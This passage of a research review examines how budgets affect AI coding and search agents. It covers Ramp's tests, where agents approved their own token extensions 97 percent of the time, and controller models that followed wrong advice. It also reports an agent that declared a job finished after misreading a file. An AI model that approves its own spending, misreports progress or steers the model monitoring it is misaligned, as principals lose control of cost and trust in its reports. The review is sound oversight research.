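| Sentence added | Token limit enforced | Tasks solved | Tokens per run | Tokens per solved task |
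|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 40,000 (hidden) | 73.5% | 10,088 | 13,720 |
| budget | 40,000 (hidden) | 76.5% | 9,281 | 12,136 |
| none | 1,532 | 53.5% | 630 | 1,179 |
| unrelated | 1,532 | 60.7% | 602 | 992 |
| budget | 1,532 | 57.9% | 609 | 1,053 |

Between the two groups with no added sentence, enforcing the cap lowered the share of tasks solved by 20.0 percentage points (95 percent interval, 15.4 to 25.0). It also cut the tokens spent per solved task almost twelvefold.

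Much of the uncapped token use produced no working repair. In the first group, 136 runs reached the hidden ceiling without one. Under the software's stopping rule, each of these runs must have used more than 20,000 tokens, so together they account for over half of the tokens the group used.

But the cap also stopped agents that would have succeeded. The uncapped group made about 109 more repairs than the silently capped group and used about 5.1 million more tokens, or roughly 47,000 per additional repair. That is 40 times the average number of tokens per repair under the cap. Those extra tokens still cost little on this model, and a principal who needed the function to work would probably have paid for them, so for that principal a cap of 1,532 tokens causes under-use.

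A somewhat higher cap might recover much of the loss. On the smaller set, agents solved 63.0 percent of tasks with a cap of one attempt, 70.8 percent with two and 82.4 percent with four, in groups of 54 to 72 runs. On the main set, however, agents solved more tasks under a silent cap of 1,000 tokens (57.4 percent) than under a silent cap of 1,532 (53.5 percent). A lower cap can't help an agent that doesn't know about it, so this gap of about four points is presumably noise, and it helps in judging the differences that disclosure made.

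### No detectable benefit from disclosure

Nabi and colleagues had chosen in advance to treat the comparison between the announced cap and the placebo as decisive. Agents that knew their budget solved 2.8 percentage points fewer tasks than those given the placebo, with an interval from 6.2 points fewer to 0.7 more. The announcement may have done nothing or slight harm, but any benefit over the placebo was probably very small. They had also decided beforehand that a difference under 10 points would not matter in practice, and by that standard the two conditions are equivalent. That standard is generous, since a company that runs thousands of repairs might well care about losing six in every hundred.

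The informed agents did not waste less, either. They used 609 tokens per run, compared with 602 for agents given the placebo, and about 6 percent more per solved task. Nabi and colleagues give no uncertainty intervals for these differences, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

Without the placebo, the experiment would have supported the opposite conclusion, that telling agents their cap helps modestly. The share of tasks solved was 4.4 percentage points higher for agents that knew their cap than for agents with an undisclosed cap and no added sentence (interval 0.7 to 8.1). But the unrelated placebo sentence raised that share by 7.2 points (4.0 to 10.5).

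It is unclear why an irrelevant sentence should help. Nabi and colleagues think that any addition to the instructions probably shifts what the model writes. They also concede that mentioning evaluations may have changed the agent's behaviour, and they tried only one placebo sentence. If the word "evaluations" made the model more careful, the placebo was not inert, and the budget sentence only did no better than another effective sentence. On these numbers, a principal should still announce the cap rather than say nothing, but an unrelated remark would do at least as well.

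The evidence that disclosure does harm is weak. An early result on the smaller set suggested that disclosure helped by 7.4 points under the tightest cap, so the researchers tested that cap on the main set with 408 runs per group. The informed agents' solve rate was 4.2 points lower than the placebo group's, with an interval from 8.1 to 0.2 points lower. The interval barely excludes zero, and the result would not be significant after correcting for the number of comparisons the researchers made. The difference is also about as large as the one between the two silent caps, which has no plausible cause but chance.

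Changing how the agent learned its budget made no clear difference either. Agents solved 58.0 percent of tasks when they saw a countdown at every turn, similar to the live counter Ramp Labs had tried earlier, and 58.7 percent when they saw a meaningless log message instead. They solved 56.5 percent when the instructions also asked them to plan their work, and 54.3 percent when the instructions warned that overrunning would end the attempt. Each of these groups had only 138 runs, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of several points.

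Both sets of bugs are public, so the model might have memorised some answers. To check, Nabi and colleagues renamed the functions in 46 tasks. Uncapped agents solved 59.8 percent of the renamed tasks, compared with 77.2 percent under the original names, which suggests that familiar names had been helping. Agents told about the cap did slightly better than the placebo group on the renamed tasks (38.0 against 34.8 percent) but worse on the originals (54.3 against 61.4). The effect of announcing the cap is therefore too unstable to base a policy on.

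### A stated budget that nothing enforces

An advisory budget restrained the agents very little. They used 9,281 tokens on average, about six times the stated limit of 1,532, and 121 of their 544 runs reached the hidden ceiling. They used 8 percent fewer tokens than agents with no budget sentence and solved 2.9 percentage points more tasks (interval 0.7 to 5.1). This comparison had no placebo, so the gain may again come from having an extra sentence rather than from its content.

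Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026), in *Budget Internalization*, found much the same when a single model reasoned through competition mathematics with no tools. Without a stated budget, its answers averaged 27,300 tokens. When the researchers told it that it had 4,000 tokens, the average fell to 23,400 and accuracy stayed at 76.1 percent. A stated budget of 16,000 tokens produced the same average length. The model seems to have reacted to being told a budget, regardless of the amount.

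### Why the prediction may have failed

The informed agents had little opportunity to manage their budgets. The loop kept prompting for another version and offered no command for finishing early, so an informed agent could use less of its budget only by writing shorter programs or getting the repair right sooner. Under the cap, 253 runs failed with no added sentence, 214 with the placebo and 229 with the announcement. The same number of runs in each group ended at the cap, so every failed run continued until the software stopped it.

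Nabi and colleagues argue that their result contradicts goal-setting theory even on its own terms, because the countdown gave agents feedback on their progress. That seems too strong, since an agent with room for two attempts sees only about one updated figure before its run ends, which is hardly enough to follow its progress. The agents may also have had little sense of how much work they could do with a given number of tokens, since Bai and colleagues found that models consistently underestimate how many they will use. The experiment is better evidence that stating a budget doesn't help in a short, rigid loop than that agents can't use a budget at all.

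### Variation between runs

Capped agents were less consistent, as measured by the variance in each task's outcome over its four runs. The variance is zero if the agent solves the task every time or never, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 if the agent solves it twice. The average variance was 0.035 to 0.039 in the groups without a cap and 0.050 to 0.059 in those with one, about one and a half times as high.

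Part of that increase follows arithmetically from the solve rate, because an agent that solves nearly three quarters of its tasks has less room for mixed outcomes than one that solves a little over half. The variance was 0.057 with the announced cap and 0.050 with the placebo, but without intervals for these figures, we can't tell whether disclosure affected consistency.

### Longer tasks and other models

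Nabi and colleagues had planned to run their main test with a leading commercial model on real problems in whole code repositories, but they had no money for cloud computing. Such tasks would give an agent told its budget more to decide, including which files to read, when to run tests and when to submit. The uncapped condition also had a hidden ceiling, which a quarter of its runs hit, so the loss from enforcement may be larger than 20 points.

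Disclosure may matter more in repository tasks. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) gave agents up to 120 commands per turn of a repository task and found that they tended to use them all on exploring and submit nothing. Partly for this reason, its set-up tells agents after each command how many they have used. The paper doesn't measure the effect of doing so, so this is only a hint. But an agent can count commands exactly, which it can't do with tokens, and Nabi and colleagues suggest repeating their experiment with a limit on rounds for this reason.

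On long tasks, an agent can also stop far too soon, which the repair loop almost ruled out. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) set a cap of 5 million tokens, and some agents improved substantially once the researchers stopped enforcing it. In one run, though, an agent read the first part of a file, ignored a warning that the output was incomplete, and concluded that a job with millions of items had only 49. It said it was finished with nearly 4.95 million tokens left.

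The choice of model may matter as much as the task. Nabi and colleagues also tried a smaller model, Qwen3 4B, but it solved only 11.1 percent of tasks without a cap and none in 108 capped runs, so its results are not evidence about the effect of disclosure. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) told two small models their total and remaining budget at every turn, and both often exceeded it. After training that penalised exceeding the budget, the models adjusted their use of steps and tokens to the stated limit. Nabi and colleagues used their models as released, and a model trained by its developer to work within budgets could respond quite differently to the same sentence about its budget.

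## Coding agents that ignore a token count and approve their own extensions

Nabi and colleagues' agents could make only about two attempts. Ramp Labs, the research arm of the business-spending company Ramp, tried similar measures on longer tasks in 2026. Ramp's *Coding agents ignore their own budgets* concludes that agents can't manage their own token budgets and that a separate system has to control the spending.

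Ramp has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells AI Token Spend Management, which it says it built with more than 1,300 businesses. According to SiliconANGLE's *Ramp targets AI’s fastest-growing cost with expanded token spend tracking* (2026), the product alerts finance teams to coming overruns. Ramp's article gives no uncertainty intervals and no figures for the robustness checks it mentions, but it does report some results that weaken its own argument.

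The coding agent was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 running in mini-swe-agent, a minimal harness (the software that carries out a model's commands and returns the output). Its only tool was bash, a command line. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from public software projects. Each run began with 50,000 tokens. If the agent used them up, it needed approval to continue, and that approval lasted until the task ended. Without approval, the run stopped and counted as incomplete.

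### A live count and a request tool

Ramp first added a live count of tokens used and remaining, out of 50,000, to the agent's instructions, with a warning that the agent would fail the task if it ran over. In more than 14,000 messages from several families of models, the agents never mentioned the budget. They could have used the count without mentioning it, but Ramp also found no meaningful change in success rates, average spending or the number of turns. Nabi and colleagues likewise found that telling agents their cap did no better than adding an irrelevant sentence.

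Ramp then told the agents that their score would fall as they used more tokens, and again saw no change. It also gave them a tool for requesting more budget, which they never used in more than 5,000 turns. They had far fewer than 5,000 real opportunities to use it, since an agent has little reason to ask until it is close to its limit. If a task takes about 50 turns, 5,000 turns is only about 100 tasks. The absence of requests would still be a clear result if many of those runs came near the limit.

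Ramp suggests that training never rewarded these models for being frugal, so they have no way to connect a decision with its price. The experiments don't test this explanation, but it is plausible because the small models that Lamb and colleagues trained to respect a budget learned to adjust.

Agents can respond to a count of the turns they have left, though. *More with Less* (Gao and Peng, 2025) gave agents a fixed number of turns on each of 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks and reminded them at each step how many remained. With a limit of 44 turns, Claude 4 Sonnet solved 60 tasks and produced no fix on 16. To estimate the effect of a limit the agent isn't told about, the paper took runs without any limit and counted every solution that had taken more than 44 turns as a failure. By that estimate, the same model would have solved 24 tasks and produced no fix on 73.

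Gao and Peng did not test a placebo, but an arbitrary extra sentence is unlikely to explain a gap that large. Their models were also older than Ramp's. The results probably differ partly because agents can count turns more easily than tokens.

### Agents that approve themselves

Because the agents ignored the budget, Ramp made them decide whether to continue. At 50,000 tokens, the agent had to call a tool that either extended the run or ended it. In one version, calling the tool with no further input extended the run, and the agent had to add the word "deny" to stop. Agents approved their own extensions 97 percent of the time. In another version, the instructions presented approving and denying as equal options, and approvals fell to 79 percent. The wording contained no information about whether the agent's code was close to working, so the 18-point drop suggests that many approvals did not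 depend on the state of the work.

Ramp suggests that approval stayed high even with neutral wording because the agent was instructed to finish the task, so it had no incentive to stop, and because models judge their own work leniently.

There is good evidence that models are lenient toward their own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) had models rate the correctness of code patches. When a model rated patches in a fresh conversation, a working patch outscored a faulty one 99 percent of the time. When the model rated patches in the conversation where it had just written them, the figure fell to between 89 and 92 percent. Telling the model that it had written the patch had little effect. Having the same model rate its patches in a fresh conversation may therefore remove much of this bias.

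An agent may approve its own extensions for reasons other than reluctance to abandon an investment. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, asked OpenAI's o4-mini to divide $20 million between two company divisions. It gave a failing division $4.65 million on average if it had funded that division earlier, and $5.18 million if a predecessor had. People in the original experiment put the most money into failures they were responsible for. But when two copies of the model discussed the decision as equals, they kept backing the earlier choice in 99.2 percent of trials, compared with 46.2 percent when one copy only advised the other. So adding a second model to the discussion doesn't by itself make the models more likely to abandon a failing choice.

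An agent that approves most of its own extensions may still be spending money sensibly. Suppose a working fix is worth *V* to the principal, finishing the run costs *c*, and the chance of success is *p*. The principal gains from an extension if *pV* is greater than *c*, or *p* > *c*/*V*. If a fix is worth $5 and finishing costs 50 cents, continuing is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 10 percent. Ramp doesn't report how many of the self-approved runs succeeded, so we can't tell from the 97 and 79 percent figures how much money the agents wasted.

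### A separate controller

Ramp next moved the decision from the coding agent to a second model, the controller. When a run reached its limit, the software froze it and sent the controller a snapshot covering the task, the tokens used, the files changed, the tests run and the commands executed. The snapshot left out the coding agent's assessment of its progress.

Ramp's scoring rule gave the controller 1 point for approving a run that went on to succeed, 0 for approving one that failed, and half a point for denying, whether or not the run would have succeeded. Approving therefore earns *p* points on average, where *p* is the chance of success, so the controller should approve only if *p* exceeds one half. In the terms used above, this rule sets the cost of finishing at half the value of a fix.

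Ramp tested six models as controllers on 100 runs that had reached the limit. With more tokens, half would have succeeded and half would still have failed, so a controller that always approved, always denied or guessed would be right about 50 percent of the time.

| Controller | Approved, among runs that would succeed | Approved, among runs that would fail | Approved overall | Correct decisions |
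|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 62% | 50% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58% | 60% | 59% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70% | 40% | 55% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 52% | 56% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 48% | 53% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72% | 38% | 55% | 67% |

Ramp's published accuracy figures contradict its statement that four of the six models approved in almost every case. A controller that nearly always approved would be right on nearly all the runs that would succeed and wrong on nearly all the rest. The figures imply that every model approved between 53 and 59 percent of runs. Unless Ramp's statement refers to a different set of runs, the controllers were only slightly too optimistic, and their main problem was telling runs that would succeed from runs that would fail.

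With 100 runs, chance alone can easily move a score by 10 points, so this test can't show that four of the models did better than guessing. Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7 probably had some ability to judge the runs. Both denied an extension to one run on the astronomy library Astropy. Haiku's reason was that the agent still seemed to be exploring, and Opus 4.7's was that the agent had changed only one file and run no tests.

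Ramp also told the controllers that about half of such runs succeed, which is true but doesn't help distinguish one run from another. Haiku's accuracy fell from 65 to 58 percent and Opus 4.7's from 67 to 61, while Opus 4.6's rose from 55 to 62. The average across the six models stayed at about 58 percent, so small differences between the models in the table mean little.

When Ramp instead supplied a probability of success for each task, all six models made the right decision every time. The models can evidently compare a probability with one half, but this doesn't help much in practice, because a principal who had reliable probabilities could do the comparison with a line of code.

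Even the best controller would be worth having only if extensions were fairly expensive. In the earlier example, where a fix is worth $5 and finishing costs 50 cents, approving all 100 runs would gain the principal an average of $2.00 a run. If Opus 4.7 made the same choices as in the table, the average gain would be only about $1.53, because it would stop 14 runs that were going to succeed. Its choices would beat both approving everything and denying everything only when finishing costs between about 31 and 65 percent of what a fix is worth. GPT-5.4's choices would never beat both. A controller might approve more often if extensions were cheaper. Ramp says it repeated the test with different payoffs, but it gives no figures.

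### Advice from a colleague

In the last set of tests, Ramp added a short recommendation from "a colleague" to the controller's input. The advice was always right in one condition and always wrong in the other.

| Controller | Correct decisions with good advice | Correct decisions with bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 98% | 6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 20% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 20% |
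| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 34% |

Most controllers largely followed the colleague's advice, and warning them that it might be wrong helped only slightly. Opus 4.6 was the exception. Ramp attributes this partly to a habit of approving and partly to closer attention to the work. For example, Opus 4.6 approved a run on the web framework Django because a patch already existed and the agent's test scripts had worked. Opus 4.7 considered the odds even, followed the colleague's advice and denied the same run, which would have succeeded.

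Deferring in this way can be sensible for a controller that can hardly judge the work itself, though Ramp treats it as the controllers' main failure. On these figures, GPT-5.4 Mini would do better with a colleague than alone if the colleague was right more than 54 percent of the time. For Opus 4.7 the threshold is about 59 percent. The risk is that the coding agent's own progress report could reach the controller as a recommendation, in which case the agent would in effect be approving itself again.

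*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 3,600 simulated shopping trips. Preselected options and social influence both changed what agents bought. More reasoning weakened the effect of defaults but strengthened the effect of social influence, particularly in smaller models. So giving a controller more time to think may make it less likely to approve by default but more easily swayed by a colleague's opinion.

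### Does the control have to sit outside the agent?

Ramp's conclusion includes a claim about enforcement and a claim about judgement. The case for outside enforcement is strong because the agents ignored a live token count, a penalty for spending and a request tool. They would not have stopped on their own, but software can stop them however they behave.

The case for moving the decision to another model is much weaker, because Ramp never had the coding agent make it on the same 100 runs under the same scoring rule. The controller, unlike the coding agent, had no stake in the work, but it also earned half a point for denying an extension, while the coding agent gained nothing by stopping. The lower approval rate could come from that reward or from the different mix of runs, rather than from the separation. Most controllers did no better than chance, so using a separate model clearly doesn't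 ensure good judgement.

Newer models have been somewhat better judges in a similar role, but using them this way is expensive. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had six general-purpose models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, read the last three steps of coding runs at regular intervals and estimate the chance of failure. The judges rated a failing run as riskier than a successful one with similar spending about 60 to 75 percent of the time.

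Stopping runs early lowers the cost per solved task only if the percentage of spending it saves is greater than the percentage added by monitoring plus the percentage of successful runs stopped by mistake. On one set of SWE-bench Verified runs, Opus 5's decisions saved 16 percent of the spending, but its checks added 45 percent and it stopped 4 percent of the runs that would have succeeded. The cost per solved task became (1 − 0.16 + 0.45)/(1 − 0.04), or about 1.35 times the cost without a monitor. Opus 5 did save money on the harder SWE-bench Pro tasks, where the runs themselves cost more. Ramp's controller would be cheaper to run than Opus 5's monitoring because it checks only once, at the limit.

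Small models trained on the outcomes of past runs are a cheaper option. Liang and colleagues trained one as a monitor, and it lowered the cost per solved task by 4.5 percent on one set of Verified runs while keeping 99 percent of the successes. On Pro runs by the same coding agent, it saved 24 percent but stopped 28 percent of the runs that would have succeeded, which a principal who needed those fixes would consider under-use.

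*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) used the same benchmark and harness as Ramp. Its small monitor, set to wrongly stop about 5 percent of the runs that would have succeeded, saved 14.6 to 20.4 percent of tokens across four coding models. A rule based only on the number of steps saved 10 to 12 percent, more than half as much as the monitor.

An unfinished run may give a controller little to judge. Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, examined 147,002 coding runs, many of them repeated attempts at the same task. After 20,000 tokens, their models could not predict which attempts at a given task would succeed. In the largest collection, the chance of ranking a successful attempt above a failed one was only 54 percent at 40,000 tokens and 56 percent at 60,000, roughly where Ramp's controllers had to decide. The models predicted success somewhat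 better across different tasks, because some tasks are harder than others. A controller that scores 67 percent on 100 runs may therefore be recognising hard tasks rather than attempts that will fail, and a principal could consider difficulty before spending any tokens.

Asking the coding agent for a probability and letting software apply the threshold wouldn't solve the problem either. *BAGEN* (2026) found that agents are too optimistic about finishing within a budget. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on exam questions. They told ten models that they would lose points for a wrong answer but not for declining to answer. The models hardly ever declined, even when the penalty was 100 times the reward. Using software to decide whether to answer, based on each model's stated confidence, reduced the losses considerably.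 But the software relied on overconfident estimates, and on the hardest exam, under heavy penalties, every model still lost more points on average than if it had declined every question.

A principal can also extend runs automatically, without a model's decision. Gao and Peng gave agents a low turn limit and a single extension if they hadn't finished. Claude 4 Sonnet, for example, received 44 turns and then 8 more. Compared with announcing the full number of turns at the start, this cut costs by 6 to 24 percent, while the number of tasks solved changed by no more than three in a hundred. If the saving is more than chance, it must come from agents working faster when given the smaller limit, because the maximum was the same under both rules and an agent that ignored the reminders would have used the same number of turns either way. Gao and Peng instead attribute the saving to giving extra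 turns only to the tasks that need them.

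## Search agents that stop early and research systems that start too many helpers

Ramp's coding agents nearly always chose to keep working, but web research agents with open-ended permission have done both too little and too much. One search agent gave up with most of its allowance unused, while a research system started 50 agents for simple questions.

### About fourteen searches, whatever the limit

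In the Google-led study *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), Liu, Wang and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. The agent had one tool that returned titles and snippets from a search and another that opened full pages. Each tool had its own limit, and software ended the run when the agent reached either one, but the agent wasn't told about the limits.

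The agent averaged 13.77 searches per question with a limit of 30 calls per tool and 14.24 with a limit of 100. About 9 percent of questions reached the limit of 30 and none reached 100, so the higher limit was in effect an open-ended permission. Under it, the agent answered only 12.6 percent of the questions correctly. According to Liu and colleagues, it stopped with most of its searches unused because it judged its answer good enough or thought it was stuck, although it still had room to take in more text.

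Their remedy, the Budget Tracker, adds text to the agent's instructions and tool results. After every result, it gives the number of searches and page visits used and remaining, followed by "Make the best use of the available resources." The opening instructions set a search strategy for each budget level. While at least 70 percent of the budget remains, the agent should send three to five varied queries at a time and open two or three pages. Between 30 and 70 percent, it should send two or three precise queries. Between 10 and 30 percent, it should send one focused query and open at most one page. Below 10 percent, it should make only essential calls.

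The tracker therefore gives the agent instructions for using its budget as well as the budget itself. An agent with 100 searches is told to explore broadly for the first 30, which is already twice as many as the untracked agent used.

### What the tracker cost and gained

Liu and colleagues measured cost as the provider's charge for tokens plus a flat $0.001 for each search or page visit. The last column below is the cost per question divided by the share of questions answered correctly.

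| Tracker | Limit per tool | Searches | Pages opened | Correct | Cost per question | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | 10 | 7.87 | 0.60 | 10.3% | 5.2¢ | 50¢ |
| no | 30 | 13.77 | 1.33 | 10.5% | 8.0¢ | 76¢ |
| no | 100 | 14.24 | 1.36 | 12.6% | 9.9¢ | 79¢ |
| yes | 10 | 8.48 | 1.09 | 12.8% | 6.8¢ | 53¢ |

At a limit of 10 calls, the tracker, which tells the agent its limit, raised accuracy from 10.3 to 12.8 percent and cost from 5.2 to 6.8 cents per question. The agent made only about one extra call per question, which cost a tenth of a cent. Nearly all of the increase came from tokens, presumably from reading more pages and the tracker's own text, so a limit on calls controls total cost only loosely.

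The tracked agent with a limit of 10 also matched the accuracy of the untracked agent with a limit of 100, at 31 percent lower cost. The smaller limit produced this saving, since the untracked agent cost even less under it, and the tracker recovered the accuracy that the smaller limit had lost. Liu and colleagues attribute the saving to budget awareness, but their comparison changes both the size of the limit and whether the agent is told its budget.

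Whether the extra spending was worthwhile depends on how much a correct answer is worth. Adding the tracker at the silent limit of 10 cost 1.6 cents more per question and produced 2.5 more correct answers per hundred questions, which works out to 64 cents per additional correct answer. Raising the silent limit to 100 instead cost about $2.04 per additional correct answer. A principal who would pay a dollar for a correct answer should want the tracker but not the higher limit, and for that principal the untracked agent was using too few of its ten searches.

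These gains are small, and some of the differences in the table may be noise, since raising the silent limit from 30 to 100 also raised accuracy by two points with only half a search more per question. But with a limit of 100, the tracker improved accuracy for all three models on all three sets of questions, by 1.0 to 2.6 points, which is hard to attribute to chance.

It is less clear which part of the tracker helped. Liu and colleagues did not test a placebo, and in Nabi and colleagues' experiment an irrelevant sentence did at least as well as a budget. The tracker's advice to start with varied queries and open more pages might help even an agent that never sees a count. In a separate test, whenever an agent proposed a conclusion, software reminded it that budget remained and asked it to look further. This improved the untracked agent's accuracy up to a point, so at least some of its stops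 were premature.

The tracker doesn't always increase use. In simulated customer-service conversations with a limit of ten calls, agents with the tracker made fewer calls (5.38 versus 6.29) and succeeded more often (55.5 versus 47.8 percent). On SWE-bench Verified, with a limit of 50 commands, Gemini 3 Flash solved 55.4 percent of tasks with the tracker and 36.8 percent without it, using about 46 commands either way. Ramp's coding agents ignored a running count in the same harness. But that count was in tokens, and it came without the tracker's advice on how to act as the budget runs out.

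### When a few searches are enough

Leaving searches unused is often the right choice. *AutoSearch* (2026) forced a small model to make a fixed number of searches. On simple factual questions, one search gave nearly the best accuracy. On questions that required several facts, accuracy peaked at three searches and then fell. *Quantifying the Accuracy and Cost Impact of Design Decisions* (McCleary and Ghawaly, 2026) showed six models how many searches they had left, and accuracy generally levelled off after about three searches.

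Even on hard questions, a higher call limit may help little. In *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a browsing test built around Korean subjects, increasing the limit from 10 calls to 20 lowered one model's accuracy by 1 point and raised another's by 4. Most models searched more on the questions they got wrong, but this doesn't show that searching does harm, because an agent naturally keeps looking when it can't find an answer.

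*SciExplore* (2026) found that GPT-5.1-search made fewer than two searches per scientific question and did poorly, while systems that searched more did better. Those systems differed in other ways too, so the extra searches may not explain their better results. The number of searches needed also depends on the question, since fourteen would be wasteful for looking up a country's capital but may be far too few for a BrowseComp question.

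### Planning and checking by the remaining budget

Liu and colleagues then built a fuller method called Budget-Aware Test-time Scaling (BATS). The agent first sorts the clues in a question into broad ones, such as a person's profession, which it uses to find candidates, and narrow ones, which it uses to check them. It keeps a branching checklist of steps, marking each as done, failed or partly done and recording the calls it used, so that it doesn't repeat a dead end.

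When the agent proposes an answer, a checking prompt is used to mark each of the question's conditions as satisfied, contradicted or impossible to verify. If all are satisfied, the agent accepts the answer. If a few remain unverified but the approach looks sound and there is enough budget, the agent continues. Otherwise it abandons the approach and starts again with a summary of what went wrong. Even after an answer is accepted, the software starts a new attempt, and it stops only when one of the tools has no calls left. A model then picks the best of the accepted answers.

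With a limit of 100 calls per tool, BATS answered 24.6 percent of BrowseComp questions correctly, compared with 12.6 percent for the untracked agent. The gain came in stages:

| Version (Gemini 2.5 Pro, limit of 100 per tool) | Correct |
|---|---|
| Untracked agent | 12.6% |
| With the tracker | 14.6% |
| With planning and checking, stopping at the first accepted answer | 18.7% |
| With further attempts until the budget runs out | 24.6% |

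BATS corrects under-use largely by no longer letting the agent decide when to stop. This change comes in the last step, which produced almost half of the improvement.

BATS made 87 searches and opened 14 pages per question, at a cost of about $1.10, eleven times what the untracked agent spent. Each additional correct answer cost about $8.30, which might be reasonable for a fact that a legal case depends on but not for a trivia question. On 200 of the questions, Liu and colleagues also let the untracked agent make repeated attempts and took its most common answer. BATS still did better at similar cost, so the improvement doesn't come only from spending more. Stopping at the first accepted answer is a cheaper compromise. On a Chinese version of the test, it reached 37 percent accuracy for about 23 cents a question, while repeated attempts needed more than 50 cents.

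### Letting software read the budget

BATS still relies on the model to make sense of its budget, a weakness that Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, set out to remove. Their method keeps several lines of inquiry open, and the model scores each by how much progress it has made. Software then picks the next one to pursue, with a probability proportional to

score^(1/*r*),

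where *r* is the fraction of the budget that remains. Suppose one line scores 0.8 and another 0.4. With the full budget left, the software picks the better line two times out of three. With a quarter left, the exponent is 4, the better line carries 16 times the weight, and the software picks it 16 times out of 17. The search spreads out early and concentrates later, whether or not the model understands how much it has left.

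Li and colleagues tested the method on multi-step questions that an agent can answer from Wikipedia, which are easier than BrowseComp's. With a 20-billion-parameter open model and at most ten calls, adding the budget rule raised average accuracy from 30.9 to 38.8 percent. With five calls, the full method scored 33.8 percent, about the same as the 33.4 percent that a majority vote over repeated attempts scored with 20 calls. Keeping several lines of search open without scoring them did worse than the majority vote because the agent spread its calls over dead ends.

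### Later tests and newer models

Two studies re-ran BATS to compare it with their own methods. *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (Fang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) allowed one to three calls and at most 500 tokens of output. With one of the three models tested, the paper's method beat BATS in 10 of 16 settings, but BATS was often strong at the higher limits. *One Policy, Any Budget* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) allowed five searches and used models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. With one of these models, BATS answered 22.7 percent of questions correctly, compared with 26.6 percent for another untrained search method and around 40 percent for agents trained to search.

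BATS evidently doesn't suit every model or limit, and an agent with three calls has little to plan. But neither study compared the same agent with and without the tracker, or gave it an allowance large enough that it might leave some unused, so the studies neither replicate nor refute the finding about early stopping.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores are also well out of date. By February 2026, the open model in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) answered 66.0 percent of a 200-question sample of BrowseComp correctly, and 68.5 percent when several agents shared the work over an average of 721 steps. *ArcticSwarm* (2026), a system of cooperating agents built on GPT-5, took 491 steps per question and started about eight helpers. Systems like these don't stop after fourteen searches, partly because of the software around the model.

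Stopping early is still a problem in more open-ended work. In pilots for *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents often explored too little before settling on an approach. The researchers then required a minimum time for early exploration, which is the delegation model's remedy for an agent that tends to do too little. In the main study, the agents still committed to unpromising approaches too quickly.

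### Fifty helpers for a simple question

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published in 2025, describes the opposite fault. A lead agent divides a question into parts and starts helper agents (subagents) to research them at the same time. Each helper has its own tools and record of what it has read, and reports back to the lead agent. Early versions started 50 helpers for simple questions. Agents also searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist and kept going when they already had enough information.

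Anthropic concluded that agents are poor at judging how much effort a question deserves, and wrote numbers into the prompt:

| Type of question | Agents | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Simple fact-finding | 1 | 3 to 10 |
| Direct comparison | 2 to 4 helpers | 10 to 15 each |
| Complex research | more than 10 helpers, with clearly divided duties | no figure |

Fifty helpers making only three calls each would make 150 calls on a question that the rules now limit to ten. The rules also set a minimum of three, which gives some protection against making too few calls.

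These rules are an advisory budget, and they work only if the lead agent classifies the question correctly. If it mistakes a simple question for complex research, the rules let it start more than ten helpers, with no upper limit, so a separate enforced cap would still be useful.

Anthropic reports that overspending on simple questions was common in early versions, but it doesn't report how often the system started 50 helpers, what they cost, or how much the rules reduced their number. Anthropic also made other changes that may have helped. When the lead agent gave vague instructions to research a semiconductor shortage, two helpers duplicated each other's work on current supply chains, so Anthropic had it give each helper a clear objective and boundaries. The post is therefore weaker evidence that the numerical rules fixed the overspending than that it occurred, for which the evidence is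 good.

Anthropic had reason not to cut effort everywhere. On its internal research test, a lead agent with helpers outperformed a single agent by 90.2 percent. In its analysis of BrowseComp, the number of tokens used explained 80 percent of the variation in performance. But the multi-agent system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, compared with about four times for a single agent, so it is wasteful for a question that one search could settle.

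### Why the errors ran in opposite directions

Neither the Gemini agent nor Anthropic's lead agent was told how much work a question was worth. The way each system organised its work may explain why the first stopped early and the second started too many helpers, though no experiment has tested this. The Gemini agent searched in rounds and could stop after any of them, so one plausible answer was enough to end the run. The lead agent had to choose how many helpers to start before seeing what they would find. Its job was also to divide questions up, and almost any question can be divided further.

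Some of the contrast may come from the questions, since BrowseComp's are hard and Anthropic's complaint was about simple ones. An agent that puts the same effort into every question will do too little on hard ones and too much on easy ones, so it could look lazy or extravagant depending on which kind it was given. Nobody has published a test of both designs on the same questions, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the agents.

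### Helpers in 2026

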